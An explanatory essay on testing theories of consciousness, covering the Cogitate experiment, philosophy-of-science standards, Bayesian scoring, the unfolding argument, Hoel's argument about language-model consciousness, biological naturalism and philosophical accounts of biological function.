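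Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants watched for two particular images. When these were a face and an object, for example, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing an image from brain activity that goes with using it for the task.

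| Question | Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | Workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries both the category and the orientation of the image | Category yes; orientation no, apart from a weak signal in MEG |
| | Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain are enough, and adding prefrontal activity gives no more information | As predicted |
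| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Workspace | Prefrontal activity surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | A surge at the start but not at the end |
| | Integrated information | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Yes for category; no for orientation |
| Which areas synchronise? | Workspace | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to the image's category | Not on the planned measure, but yes on an additional one |
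| | Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasts | Only brief synchrony |

To find out which brain areas carried the content, the researchers trained programs to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. With recordings from inside the skull, the programs distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal cortex (chance was 50%). They identified the orientation of a face about 95% of the time using the back of the brain, but did no better than chance (33%) using the prefrontal cortex. With MEG, they reached 35% using the prefrontal cortex, and even that signal may have come from elsewhere.

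The results on duration were worse for the workspace theory. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed a surge at both the start and the end of the image. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern. Participants' experience clearly changed when a face was replaced by a blank screen, and if the workspace holds the contents of consciousness, that change should have appeared there.

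At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image was shown. This was enough for integrated information theory to pass that test, although only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes tracked duration. The theory's biggest problem was that the researchers did not find sustained synchrony between these areas. Its proponents identify consciousness with a network's causal structure, so they expected the areas to remain connected throughout the experience. The researchers could be less sure of this failure, because they had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

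Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, but a commentary on the first results, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, said that "if IIT did not win, its contender certainly did worse."

One objection is that participants saw every image clearly, so the study could not compare seen and unseen images and may have tracked the processing of images instead of consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the processes each theory treats as necessary occur when people are plainly conscious of something, not looking for the neural correlate of consciousness. This is a good answer for the failed predictions but a weaker one for the successful ones, because faces and words that people do not consciously see also activate the areas that respond to faces and words.

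### What a failed prediction counts against

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that scientists should try to find such observations. On a simple version of this view, both theories tested in the Cogitate experiment are false because they made false predictions.

But each prediction followed from a core claim together with auxiliary hypotheses, so a false prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Ferrante and colleagues note that they tested proposals about where in the brain each theory's mechanism is located, because the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. A workspace theorist could give up the claim that the workspace involves the prefrontal cortex and still hold that consciousness depends on a workspace.

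Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought that scientists usually respond to failure in this way and that doing so can be rational. He proposed judging a research programme, meaning a core and the successive hypotheses that scientists build around it. A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Scientists abandon a programme only when they have a better one.

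The Cogitate researchers adopted a version of this approach, which is useful for judging the theorists' responses. Suppose workspace theorists now said that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts an image's category but broadcasts its orientation only when the person needs it. They could then predict that orientation would become detectable there once participants had to use it. The revision would be progressive if that prediction held, but saying only that the electrodes must have missed the signal would not be.

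*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro 2024) reports that Dehaene defended the workspace theory after the first Cogitate results and said that a proper evaluation should wait for a second experiment. This is reasonable by Lakatos's standard. But Lakatos did not say how long scientists may wait, so a theorist can always ask for one more experiment.

### Whether the tests were severe

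A theory can also pass a test too easily. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a true hypothesis would probably pass it and a false one would probably fail. Negro's example is the 1919 measurement of starlight bending near the sun. Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's predicted 0.87. The two expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61, with margins of error of 0.18 and 0.45. Those results would have been unlikely if Newton had been right.

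Negro argues that the Cogitate test of which brain areas carry conscious content was not severe in this sense. Higher-order theorists, like global workspace theorists, expect the prefrontal cortex to be involved, and recurrent processing theorists, like integrated information theorists, expect the back of the brain to be sufficient. Researchers could therefore have found the content in the prefrontal cortex even if there were no global workspace, and at the back of the brain even if integrated information had nothing to do with consciousness.

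Mayo's standard applies to specific hypotheses, not to whole theories. The experiment may have severely tested the hypothesis that the prefrontal cortex carries information about orientation, but Negro's main point is that this is not a severe test of the workspace theory. He concludes that severity cannot be the only standard, since the experiment was plainly informative. He suggests that researchers also consider whether a theorist predicted a result or accommodated it later, how closely the prediction depends on the theory's core, and how bold the prediction was, given what people already believed.

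*Beyond Cortical Signatures* similarly concludes from the overlap between theories that the more serious problem may lie in the measurements. If several theories predict activity in the same part of the brain, recording more activity there will not distinguish between them.

Thomas Kuhn's account of science offers another reason for caution. Kuhn thought that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a shared set of beliefs and methods that determines which problems are worth solving and how to solve them. The study of light had no paradigm before Newton, and rival schools used different methods and emphasised the phenomena that their own theories explained best. Negro and colleagues see the same pattern in the experiments that Yaron and colleagues analysed. If consciousness research is still at this stage, it may be too early to ask which of its theories count as scientific.

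### The dispute over pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after the Cogitate researchers first announced their results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading theory and said it had survived a serious test. They argued that the experiment had tested only peripheral claims, many of which other theories share, and that the theory as a whole was not testable. They also objected to some of its implications, including that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious.

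Many researchers who did not accept the theory thought the label went too far. Chalmers, who formulated the hard problem, called the label disproportionate. In 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues again argued that the theory was untestable. Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and his colleagues replied that the disagreement was a clash between two paradigms.

The theory's proponents can point to predictions that follow closely from its core. One example, from Albantakis's *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), is that changing the connections between neurons should change a person's experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same, which few other theorists would expect. Albantakis also argues that the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience, although it has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum is poorly integrated because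 it is made up of separate modules and signals run through it mostly in one direction.

As critics say, nobody can measure the theory's central quantity, integrated information, in a brain. Calculating it requires considering every state of a system and every way of dividing the system up. Six units that can each be on or off have 64 possible states, and 100 such units have about 10³⁰. Proponents therefore calculate the quantity for networks of a few units and draw general lessons about larger ones. Some philosophers distinguish a "weak" version of the theory, which links consciousness to certain brain measurements, from a "strong" version, which identifies consciousness with causal structure in any system. Experiments on people bear mostly on the weak version.

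If a theory were pseudoscience whenever experiments could test only its periphery, the workspace theory would count as pseudoscience too, because on Lakatos's account nobody ever tests a core claim without auxiliary hypotheses. Popper's criterion is no easier to apply, since a strict reading would also exclude string theory. The letter's charge is more reasonable as a complaint about claims that go far beyond the evidence, such as the one about logic gates, which cannot confirm or refute the theory by reporting their experience. Some critics go further and argue, independently of the Cogitate results, that no experiment could support a theory of this kind.

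### Scoring theories with Bayes' rule

Philosophers and scientists who want to say how much a result supports a theory often use Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of a theory T after one has observed evidence E:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Here P(T) is how probable the theory seemed beforehand, P(E | T) is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall.

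Suppose two theories, A and B, seem equally likely, and we ignore all others. A certain brain response has an 80% chance of appearing in an experiment if A is true and a 50% chance if B is true.

- **If the response appears,** its overall probability was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability of A becomes 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%, and that of B falls to about 38%.
- **If it does not appear,** the overall probability of that outcome was 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The probability of A becomes 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%, and that of B rises to about 71%.

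A gains 12 percentage points if the prediction succeeds and loses 21 if it fails. This helps explain why the Cogitate researchers learned more from the failed predictions than from the successful ones. A prediction that would probably come true whichever theory was right provides only weak evidence if it succeeds, but can still provide strong evidence if it fails.

If a third theory, C, also gives the response an 80% chance, and each theory starts with a probability of one third, then observing the response raises A and C to about 38% each and lowers B to about 24%. A and C are still equally likely, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between them. This example illustrates Negro's worry about the prefrontal cortex.

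We can use the same rule to divide the blame for a failed prediction. Suppose we think a theory's core is 60% likely and an independent auxiliary hypothesis is 50% likely. If both are true, the predicted response has a 90% chance of appearing, and otherwise it has a 10% chance. If the response does not appear, the probability of the core falls from 60% to about 45%, and that of the auxiliary hypothesis from 50% to about 32%. The theorist may reasonably blame the auxiliary hypothesis first, but should also have less confidence in the core.

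In 2023 Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed using Bayesian methods to score adversarial collaborations. As Negro and colleagues, two of whom are Corcoran and Hohwy, describe the procedure, it works like this:

1. The rivals agree on an experiment and on the quantities to measure.
2. Each makes a "Bayesian bet" by saying how probable different values of those quantities are.
3. Statisticians build these bets into a model for each theory and fit the models to the data.
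4. They compare the models by their evidence, which is the probability that each gave to the data, averaged over all the values its theorist thought possible.

Comparing theories by how probable they made the data rewards specific predictions that turn out to be right. Suppose a cautious theorist gives each of ten possible outcomes a 10% chance, while a bold one gives 73% to a single outcome and 3% to each of the others. If that single outcome occurs, the data favour the bold theory by about 7 to 1, and if any other occurs, they favour the cautious theory by about 3 to 1. A model also scores lower if it has to change a lot to fit the data, so a theorist cannot win by making a model flexible enough to fit anything.

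Lakatos complained that Bayesians estimate only the probabilities of low-level predictions, never reject anything, and leave out theories and explanations. Negro and colleagues reply that statisticians can build models with several levels, in which general theoretical claims constrain specific predictions. They add that repeated testing can gradually lower the probability of a hypothesis until scientists have, for practical purposes, rejected it.

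A more serious difficulty is that theorists have to estimate these probabilities by judgement. The core of the workspace theory doesn't determine whether a second surge of prefrontal activity has an 80% or a 50% chance of appearing, so a theorist can choose the lower figure to make a failed prediction count less against the theory. If theorists state their figures in advance, others can at least check whether they hedged. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, proposes a similar way to score the large amount of evidence already published, though in that case the judgements come after the results.

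### Newer tests

The Intrepid consortium plans to use Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston's scheme in its own adversarial collaboration. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments. The blind spot is the part of each eye where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light-sensitive cells. Integrated information theorists predict that the unusual connections in the matching part of the brain will distort the space people experience there, even without neural activity. This prediction is closer to the core of their theory than one about which part of the brain is active. According to the protocol, the results will be more informative about integrated information theory than about its rivals in the experiment.

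Researchers also plan to test the Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published their *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in February 2026. Animal experiments can provide recordings from single neurons, which Ferrante and colleagues lacked and named as a limitation of their study. But the researchers will have to assume that the animals are conscious of the stimuli, which requires the kind of marker that is still in dispute.

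Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, argue that the theories are unlikely to converge, and that even the most widely debated cases have done little to advance the disputes between theories. An adversarial collaboration compares only a few theories at a time, and 22 theories make 231 possible pairs. Researchers would not need to test every pair, because one experiment can bear on several theories and some predictions overlap. But they would have to choose which theories are worth testing before they had experimental results to guide the choice.

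## Arguments that rule out theories before any experiment

Researchers could narrow the list of theories by setting aside any that no experiment could support. Suppose somebody claims that everything in the universe, rulers included, doubled in size overnight, and that the laws of physics changed to match. Every ruler would give the same reading whether or not this was true. The claim might be true, but we can tell without measuring anything that no measurement could support it.

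Some neuroscientists and philosophers argue against a theory of consciousness by describing two systems that would give the same reports, although the theory counts only one of them as conscious. They then ask what evidence could show that the theory is right about the difference. The answer depends on what counts as evidence of consciousness, and critics of these arguments mostly attack them on this point.

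### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) criticised what they call causal structure theories, according to which a system is conscious because its parts affect one another in the right way. Their main examples are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. Both require a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, for consciousness. Signals in a feedforward network travel only from input to output, so its integrated information is zero.

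The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. If two systems always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no experiment can tell them apart except by looking inside them.
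4. Researchers cannot use brain activity to decide in advance which systems are conscious, because they are trying to find out how brain activity gives rise to consciousness.
5. So if causal structure theorists accept that the feedforward network may be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could support them, and their theory is outside science.

The second premise relies on mathematical theorems. With enough units, networks of either type can match any input-output function as closely as one likes.

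A network of two units, A and B, shows how unfolding works. Both units start off. A light may flash at any of three ticks of a clock. At each tick, A comes on if the light flashes or if B was on at the previous tick, and B comes on if A was on at the previous tick. The network reports "yes" if either unit is on. If the light flashes only at the first tick, this happens:

| Tick | Light | A | B | Report |
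|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flash | On | Off | Yes |
| 2 | Dark | Off | On | Yes |
| 3 | Dark | On | Off | Yes |

The units pass the activity back and forth, so the network keeps a record of the flash. To find its integrated information, we look for the cut that least disrupts how its parts affect one another. While the light is off, A's state determines B's next state, and B's determines A's. If we cut the link from A to B, B's next state becomes a coin toss, which loses one bit of information. Cutting the link from B to A does the same to A. Every cut loses information, so the integrated information is above zero.

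To unfold the network, we build a separate pair of units for each tick:

- **Tick 1.** A1 comes on if the light flashes. Nothing feeds B1, so it stays off.
- **Tick 2.** A2 comes on if the light flashes or B1 was on. B2 comes on if A1 was on.
- **Tick 3.** A3 comes on if the light flashes or B2 was on. B3 comes on if A2 was on. The network reports "yes" if A3 or B3 is on.

When the light flashes at the first tick, A1, B2 and A3 come on in turn, just as A, B and A did before. For each of the eight possible patterns of light and dark over three ticks, the two networks give the same final report, which is "yes" unless the light never flashed. But signals in the unfolded network only travel from earlier pairs to later ones, so cutting every link from a later pair back to an earlier one changes nothing. One such cut is enough to make the integrated information zero. According to integrated information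 theory, the original pair has a tiny amount of experience while it remembers the flash, and the unfolded network has none.

Doerig and colleagues also showed how to make a network's integrated information as high as one likes without changing its output. They insert a device with a great deal of integrated information into a feedforward network. The device performs a reversible operation on the signals, and a feedforward stage then reverses it. Using a similar method, they describe a network that would report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was smelling ham.

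Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say they could hear the rain. A causal structure theorist must either accept this report and give up the theory, or say that the person's hearing has changed in a way that no experiment could detect.

Doerig and colleagues accept that waking human brains have high integrated information. They attribute this to efficiency, because a feedforward brain would usually need many more neurons and would not fit in a skull. Integrated information could then be a good marker of consciousness in humans without being what consciousness is. This would explain why the test that measures the brain's response to a magnetic pulse can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

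They think global neuronal workspace theory escapes the argument because it identifies consciousness with the function of making information widely available. They sketch a feedforward network in which each layer copies the contents of the workspace to the next, and other processes can read them from any layer. But the argument would apply to a version of the theory that required the broadcasting to involve loops.

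### Which premise the critics reject

The psychologist Marius Usher rejects the claim that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent. A recurrent network's behavior depends on its own state as well as its input, so it can remain active without any input, as the brain does in dreams. Networks that match in normal operation can also differ when researchers interfere with them. Suppose the light in our example flashes only at the second tick and unit B is broken. The recurrent network reports "no" at the third tick, because A has no working partner to keep the activity going. But if B2 is broken in the unfolded network, B3 can still receive the signal from A2, and the network reports "yes".

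Doerig and colleagues count interventions such as electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs, so they can reply that a larger feedforward network would match the responses to these as well. This works for any list of interventions that the designer knows in advance. Defenders of the argument also have a version without feedforward networks, in which a computer simulation of somebody's brain controls a robot. The robot would respond as that person does, although the computer's causal structure is very different from the brain's.

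Kleiner rejects the fourth premise. He showed that the premises would count against almost every theory of consciousness, and concluded that researchers must be allowed to use measures of brain activity when they test theories. For instance, they could disrupt recurrent activity in a visual area and ask people whether their experience changed. This test doesn't assume that recurrence is necessary for consciousness, and its result could count against the theory that it is. Doerig and colleagues could still reply that disrupting recurrent activity also disrupts the functions it performs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recurrence or the functions matter.

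The problem also arises for other theories, including global workspace theory. In 1981 Block described a machine that finds each of its responses in an enormous table, to show that two systems can behave alike while processing information very differently. If the machine's responses matched those of a person with a global workspace, reports could not show which of them was conscious. Defenders of the unfolding argument answer that if we define the workspace by its function, the machine has one too. But the machine only looks up stored answers, and it is hard to see what it broadcasts or to which processes. If matching the person's responses is enough to have a workspace, the theory has become a form of behaviourism, the view that consciousness consists in behaving in certain ways.

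Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, object to the premises about reports and input-output functions. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think Doerig and colleagues assumed behaviourism and functionalism from the start. They in effect add "except for consciousness" to the claim that no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function. If integrated information theory is true, the two systems differ in consciousness, but an outside observer still needs a way to find out. Critics therefore also appeal to first-person evidence, arguing that we do not need to ask an alert person whether they can see a large, bright picture in front of them, because we know that we would see it.

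Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that this makes the problem worse. If the same reports can accompany any experience or none, people's experiences have no effect on what they say about them. But proponents of integrated information theory base its axioms on what people can tell about their own experience, so anyone who accepts the theory loses their reason to trust its axioms. The theory's proponents could reply that reports fail to match experience only in specially built systems, and that in human brains the causal structure that constitutes an experience also produces the report. This is a reasonable answer for humans, although it assumes that the theory is right about them.

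Negro questions the step from the premises to the conclusion. He argues that a theory based on the structure of experience is not circular, because it has support before anyone applies it to a feedforward network. He also denies that falsifiability separates science from non-science. On this view, we could come to trust a theory because it explains human experience, and then rely on it for unfamiliar systems. A defender could add that we trust other people's reports partly because their brains resemble ours, and that a feedforward robot lacks this resemblance.

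### The dilemma for testable theories

Kleiner later worked with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on a general version of the problem. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe a test of a theory as a comparison between two things:

- **Prediction.** The theorist takes data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, and uses the theory to work out what the system is experiencing.
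- **Inference.** The experimenter takes the system's reports or other behaviour and works out from these what it is experiencing.

In symbols, pred and inf both map O, the data an experiment could produce, to E, the possible experiences. Each dataset o has an internal part, oᵢ, used for the prediction, and a report part, oᵣ, used for the inference. The theory fails a test if the inferred experience, inf(o), is not among the experiences it allows, pred(o).

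Suppose that the two kinds of data are independent, meaning that the inside of a system can vary while its reports stay the same. Kleiner and Hoel then argue as follows:

1. Take any report, such as "I see a cat", and a system that gives it.
2. The theory does not make the same prediction for every system, so some other internal data would lead to an incompatible prediction.
3. Because the data are independent, there could be a system with those internal data that also reports seeing a cat.
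4. The experimenter draws the same inference about both systems, because their reports are the same. The two predictions are incompatible, so at least one of them conflicts with the inference.
5. The same is true of every possible report. So either every inference from reports is wrong, or the theory is false.

For example, the two small networks both report "yes", but integrated information theory predicts a little experience in one and none in the other. An experimenter who relies on the reports would infer the same thing about both networks, so the theory's prediction conflicts with that inference in at least one case. Kleiner and Hoel attribute the problem to the way researchers test theories, not to integrated information theory in particular, because a computer program or a lookup table could replace a brain just as well as a feedforward network could.

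The two kinds of data could instead be strictly dependent, meaning that the reports determine the internal data the theorist uses, oᵢ = f(oᵣ). For example, a theory might say that people are conscious of exactly what they can report. Its predictions could never conflict with anybody's reports. We could evaluate it without running an experiment, just by knowing which reports were possible. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or unfalsifiable.

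They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory and attention schema theory. It doesn't fit the workspace theory as its proponents test it, because the Cogitate results went against some of its predictions. A theory that identified consciousness with whatever is available for report, and made no claims about the brain, would be a better example.

Kleiner and Hoel do not think other sciences face the same dilemma. Physicists relating temperature to the motion of molecules can measure the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by another method. In research on consciousness, the same physical system produces both the brain data and the reports. The contrast is weaker if experience is a physical process. A thermometer measures temperature by responding to moving molecules. If an experience is a process in the brain, a report that this process causes is likewise a response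 to the experience.

They see room between the two extremes for what they call lenient dependency, in which reports would constrain the internal data without fixing them completely. In 2021 they knew of no theory or method that fitted this description. A theory could also avoid the problem by holding that experience changes what happens in the physical world beyond what physics alone would predict. Researchers could then look for those changes, but few scientists expect to find any.

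Researchers could also restrict their inferences to human reports, which would exclude lookup tables and unusual networks. Kleiner and Hoel reject this because it would mean that the behaviour of other animals carries no information about consciousness, although scientists use behaviour to study octopuses. They also think magnetic pulses could probably change a human brain enough to change a theory's prediction without changing the person's report.

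Researchers can take a middle course between trusting every system's reports equally and trusting only those of humans, by giving behaviour more weight the more a system resembles creatures whose consciousness is not in doubt. Bayne and colleagues recommend this when they extend tests step by step. An experimenter who did this could infer an experience of a cat from a person's report but not from a lookup table's, so the fourth step of the argument would fail. The inference would then rely partly on internal data, which may make it a case of lenient dependency. However, researchers might use a favoured theory to decide which resemblances matter, and so protect that theory from refutation.

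Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, responded to an early version of the argument by claiming that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no such substitutions. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, responds to functionalists by comparing a program with the shortest program that computes the same input-output function. If a theory makes different predictions about the two programs, those predictions conflict even though the programs' reports are the same. If it always makes the same prediction about both, it depends only on inputs and outputs, not on the details of the original program.

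Hoel applies this to language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models do not keep learning after release, so a fixed replacement such as a lookup table could give the same outputs. Hoel holds that no falsifiable, non-trivial theory could count the replacement as conscious. He infers that no such theory could count the language model as conscious either, and concludes that the model is not conscious. The argument does not apply to humans because they learn continually, so a fixed replacement would soon stop matching them.

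Hoel's conclusion depends on his assumption that a true, testable theory of consciousness exists. Without it, he would have shown only that nobody could have good scientific grounds for calling a language model conscious. A critic might also say that a large enough lookup table could list responses to every possible life history, including any learning. Hoel's argument would then apply to humans too, unless there is a reason to exclude such a table.

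### Whether only living things can be conscious

Many people suspect that a lookup table or a computer could not be conscious because it isn't alive. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties and not on computation alone.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connects subjectivity with being a living agent, and part of his argument concerns metabolism, the chemical activity by which cells obtain energy and maintain themselves. A cell has to control what crosses its boundary, and it falls apart if it stops working. Random motion constantly jostles the molecules that carry out its processes, whereas the switching in a computer chip is orderly. Nervous systems evolved from this kind of cellular activity. A computer could copy the pattern of signals between neurons while leaving out most of what neurons do, so Godfrey-Smith doubts that copying the pattern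 would give it a mind like an animal's.

In a related argument, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that software and hardware cannot be cleanly separated in brains, as they can in computers. The brain changes continuously, while a digital computer moves through separate states. Organisms also produce and maintain their own components (autopoiesis). On Seth's account, the brain's most basic predictions concern the state of the body and help to keep it alive, and feelings such as hunger and fear depend on them.

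In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask which forms of biological naturalism researchers could test. They distinguish two forms according to whether living things can process information in ways that machines cannot.

In the intrinsic form, a machine could in principle process information exactly as the brain does, but only the living brain would be conscious. An electrical circuit and a system of water pipes can both compute whether two inputs are on, and on this view the physical difference between them could matter for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig reply with a version of the unfolding argument. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does the same processing. The patient behaves as before and insists nothing has changed. A defender of the intrinsic form may believe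 that the patient's consciousness has changed or gone, but no experiment could show this.

They also mention a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes of light when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through implanted electrodes. They think a defender of the intrinsic form would always have to doubt this report. This example is weaker than the chip example because the electrodes stimulated living brain tissue, which could have supplied any biological ingredient the experience needed.

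In the other form of biological naturalism, living things can process information in ways that machines cannot, and consciousness depends on this processing. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that researchers can test this, provided that biological naturalists identify a feature unique to living things and show that it matters for consciousness. A difference between brains and computers is not enough. Seth notes that tiny differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a digital computer with limited precision cannot exactly follow a continuous brain. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that the weather is chaotic too. Computers cannot follow it exactly for long, but they can still simulate how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Nobody has shown that consciousness depends on the exact path of the brain's activity rather than its general pattern.

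They treat autopoiesis the same way. If it enables a certain kind of processing, biological naturalists should say which kind and how it affects consciousness. If they say that autopoiesis matters whether or not it has any observable consequences, their claim takes the intrinsic form again. The testable form is also compatible with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Both would be true if only living things could carry out those computations.

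Defenders of the intrinsic form can point out that the chip case raises the same problem for functionalism. Functionalists and biological naturalists both expect the patient to report being conscious, though only functionalists expect the patient to remain conscious. The reports cannot decide between them, so if the biological naturalist's claim is untestable, the functionalist's is too. Klatzmann and Doerig can answer that we should believe people who say they are conscious unless we have a reason not to. That is a sensible rule for ordinary people, but the dispute is over whether the chip gives us such a reason.

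Biological naturalists' best reply is to look for that reason in living creatures. Suppose researchers found a metabolic process that rose and fell with consciousness in people and other animals and explained the known markers of consciousness better than any description of the brain's computations did. The process would affect reports in living brains, so experiments could count for or against it. Biological naturalists could then argue, as an inference to the best explanation, that a chip without this process probably lacks consciousness, even if it produces the same reports by other means. Doctors reason similarly when they trust a test for a virus over a patient's symptoms.

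This would support the intrinsic form indirectly, although the claim about the chip still could not be tested directly. A functionalist could say that the process mattered only because of the computations it made possible. Researchers would have to judge which explanation was better, as they do whenever they extend a theory to cases they cannot check.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, 2026) offers a way to state what remains in dispute. It arranges theories by the level of description that each treats as critical for consciousness, from behaviour and computation through causal structure to the organism and its relation to its environment. Self-maintenance is something an organism does, so a theory can treat it as essential without claiming that the organism's material is special. The paper's illustrative estimates of the probability that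 current language models are conscious ran from below 1% to about 80%. They depended as much on which level was taken to be critical as on how the evidence about the models was interpreted.

Biological naturalists still need a feature that meets both of Klatzmann and Doerig's conditions. Dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines signals arriving at its different branches, is one candidate. Experiments have linked it to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same thing.

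## What it means for consciousness to have a biological function

Consciousness might not benefit living things even if it depends on processes that only they carry out, as biological naturalists believe. A heart thumps as it pumps, but an animal with a silent heart would live just as well. Before asking whether the feeling of pain is more like the pumping or the thumping, we need to know why pumping is the heart's function and thumping is not.

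### Three accounts of function

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump, because people have hearts because hearts pump blood. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright with turning the debate in a new direction. But this definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose of poisonous gas, breathes in the gas and passes out before fixing it. The leak is still there because it lets gas out, but letting gas out isn't its function.

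Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by defining a trait's function as whatever earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour it. On this selected-effect account, the leak has no function because selection had nothing to do with it. The account also makes sense of malfunction, because a failing heart still has the function of pumping if selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping.

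A trait's evolutionary history can be a misleading guide to its current function, however. Fitch and colleagues point out that feathers evolved before powered flight, and that ostriches kept theirs after their ancestors stopped flying. Flight explains the origin of an ostrich's wing feathers but not their current function, which may be display or temperature regulation. Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed counting as functions only the effects that explain why selection has kept a trait in the recent past.

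In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that does not refer to history. On his causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to circulation, which William Harvey could work out in the seventeenth century without knowing about evolution. But almost any effect counts as a function if one chooses the right capacity. The heart's thumping, for example, contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease. Some defenders accept this and say that the choice of capacity depends on what a researcher wants to explain.

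Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, wanted functions to explain why a trait exists and also to concern what it does now. They began with systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, so it maintains the conditions it needs. They don't think its parts have functions, because all of them contribute in the same way to a single flame. On their organisational account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

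1. The trait helps to maintain the organisation of a system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system produces different structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

Circulating blood is a function of the heart because it keeps the body alive, and the body in turn builds and feeds the heart. The thumping sound the heart makes does nothing to maintain the body, so it isn't a function.

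### Felt pain and the dog without a past

Suppose a dog steps on a thorn. Its nerves signal the damage, it lifts its paw, and presumably it hurts. Detecting damage has a function on all three accounts. Whether the hurting has one depends on different facts in each case:

| Account | What would give the hurting a function |
|---|---|
| Selected effect | Among the dog's ancestors, selection favoured damage signals that hurt over signals that did not, because they hurt |
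| Causal role | The hurting now contributes to some capacity of the dog, such as learning to avoid thorns |
| Organisational | The hurting helps to keep the dog alive, and the dog's body produces it |

The selected-effect condition is the hardest to check. If every animal that detected damage in this way also felt pain, natural selection never favored animals that felt pain over animals that detected damage in the same way without feeling it. Pain may then have spread only because it came with the detection.

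The accounts also differ over back pain that lasts for years after an injury has healed. On the selected-effects account, the pain system is malfunctioning if selection favoured pain because it protects injuries. On the causal-role account, the pain may have a function by contributing to whatever capacity a researcher chooses to study, even if the person would be better off without it. On the organisational account, the pain has a function only if it helps to maintain the person.

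The accounts disagree most sharply about an animal with no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of him. Suppose it assembled a copy of the dog instead. The copy's heart pumps, and the copy yelps when it steps on a thorn. On the selected-effect account, its heart and its pain have no functions, because it has no ancestors. On the causal-role account, they have the same functions as in any other dog. The organisational account gives nearly the same answer, since the copy's body maintains its heart from then on. But lightning produced the heart, so defenders of the organisational account must decide whether maintenance is enough to give it a function.

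Mossio and colleagues similarly object that, on the selected-effect account, calling pumping the heart's function tells us nothing about how the present body works. A selected-effect theorist can reply that functions are supposed to explain why dogs have hearts, and that no such explanation exists for the copy. This reply is consistent, but a vet treating the copy would still need Cummins's notion of function.

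The copy is a bigger problem for philosophers who define mental states partly by what selection favoured them for. If pain is the state that selection favoured for protecting injuries, the copy is not in pain when it yelps, even though its brain is exactly like an ordinary dog's. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason to treat whether something hurts and what pain is for as separate questions.

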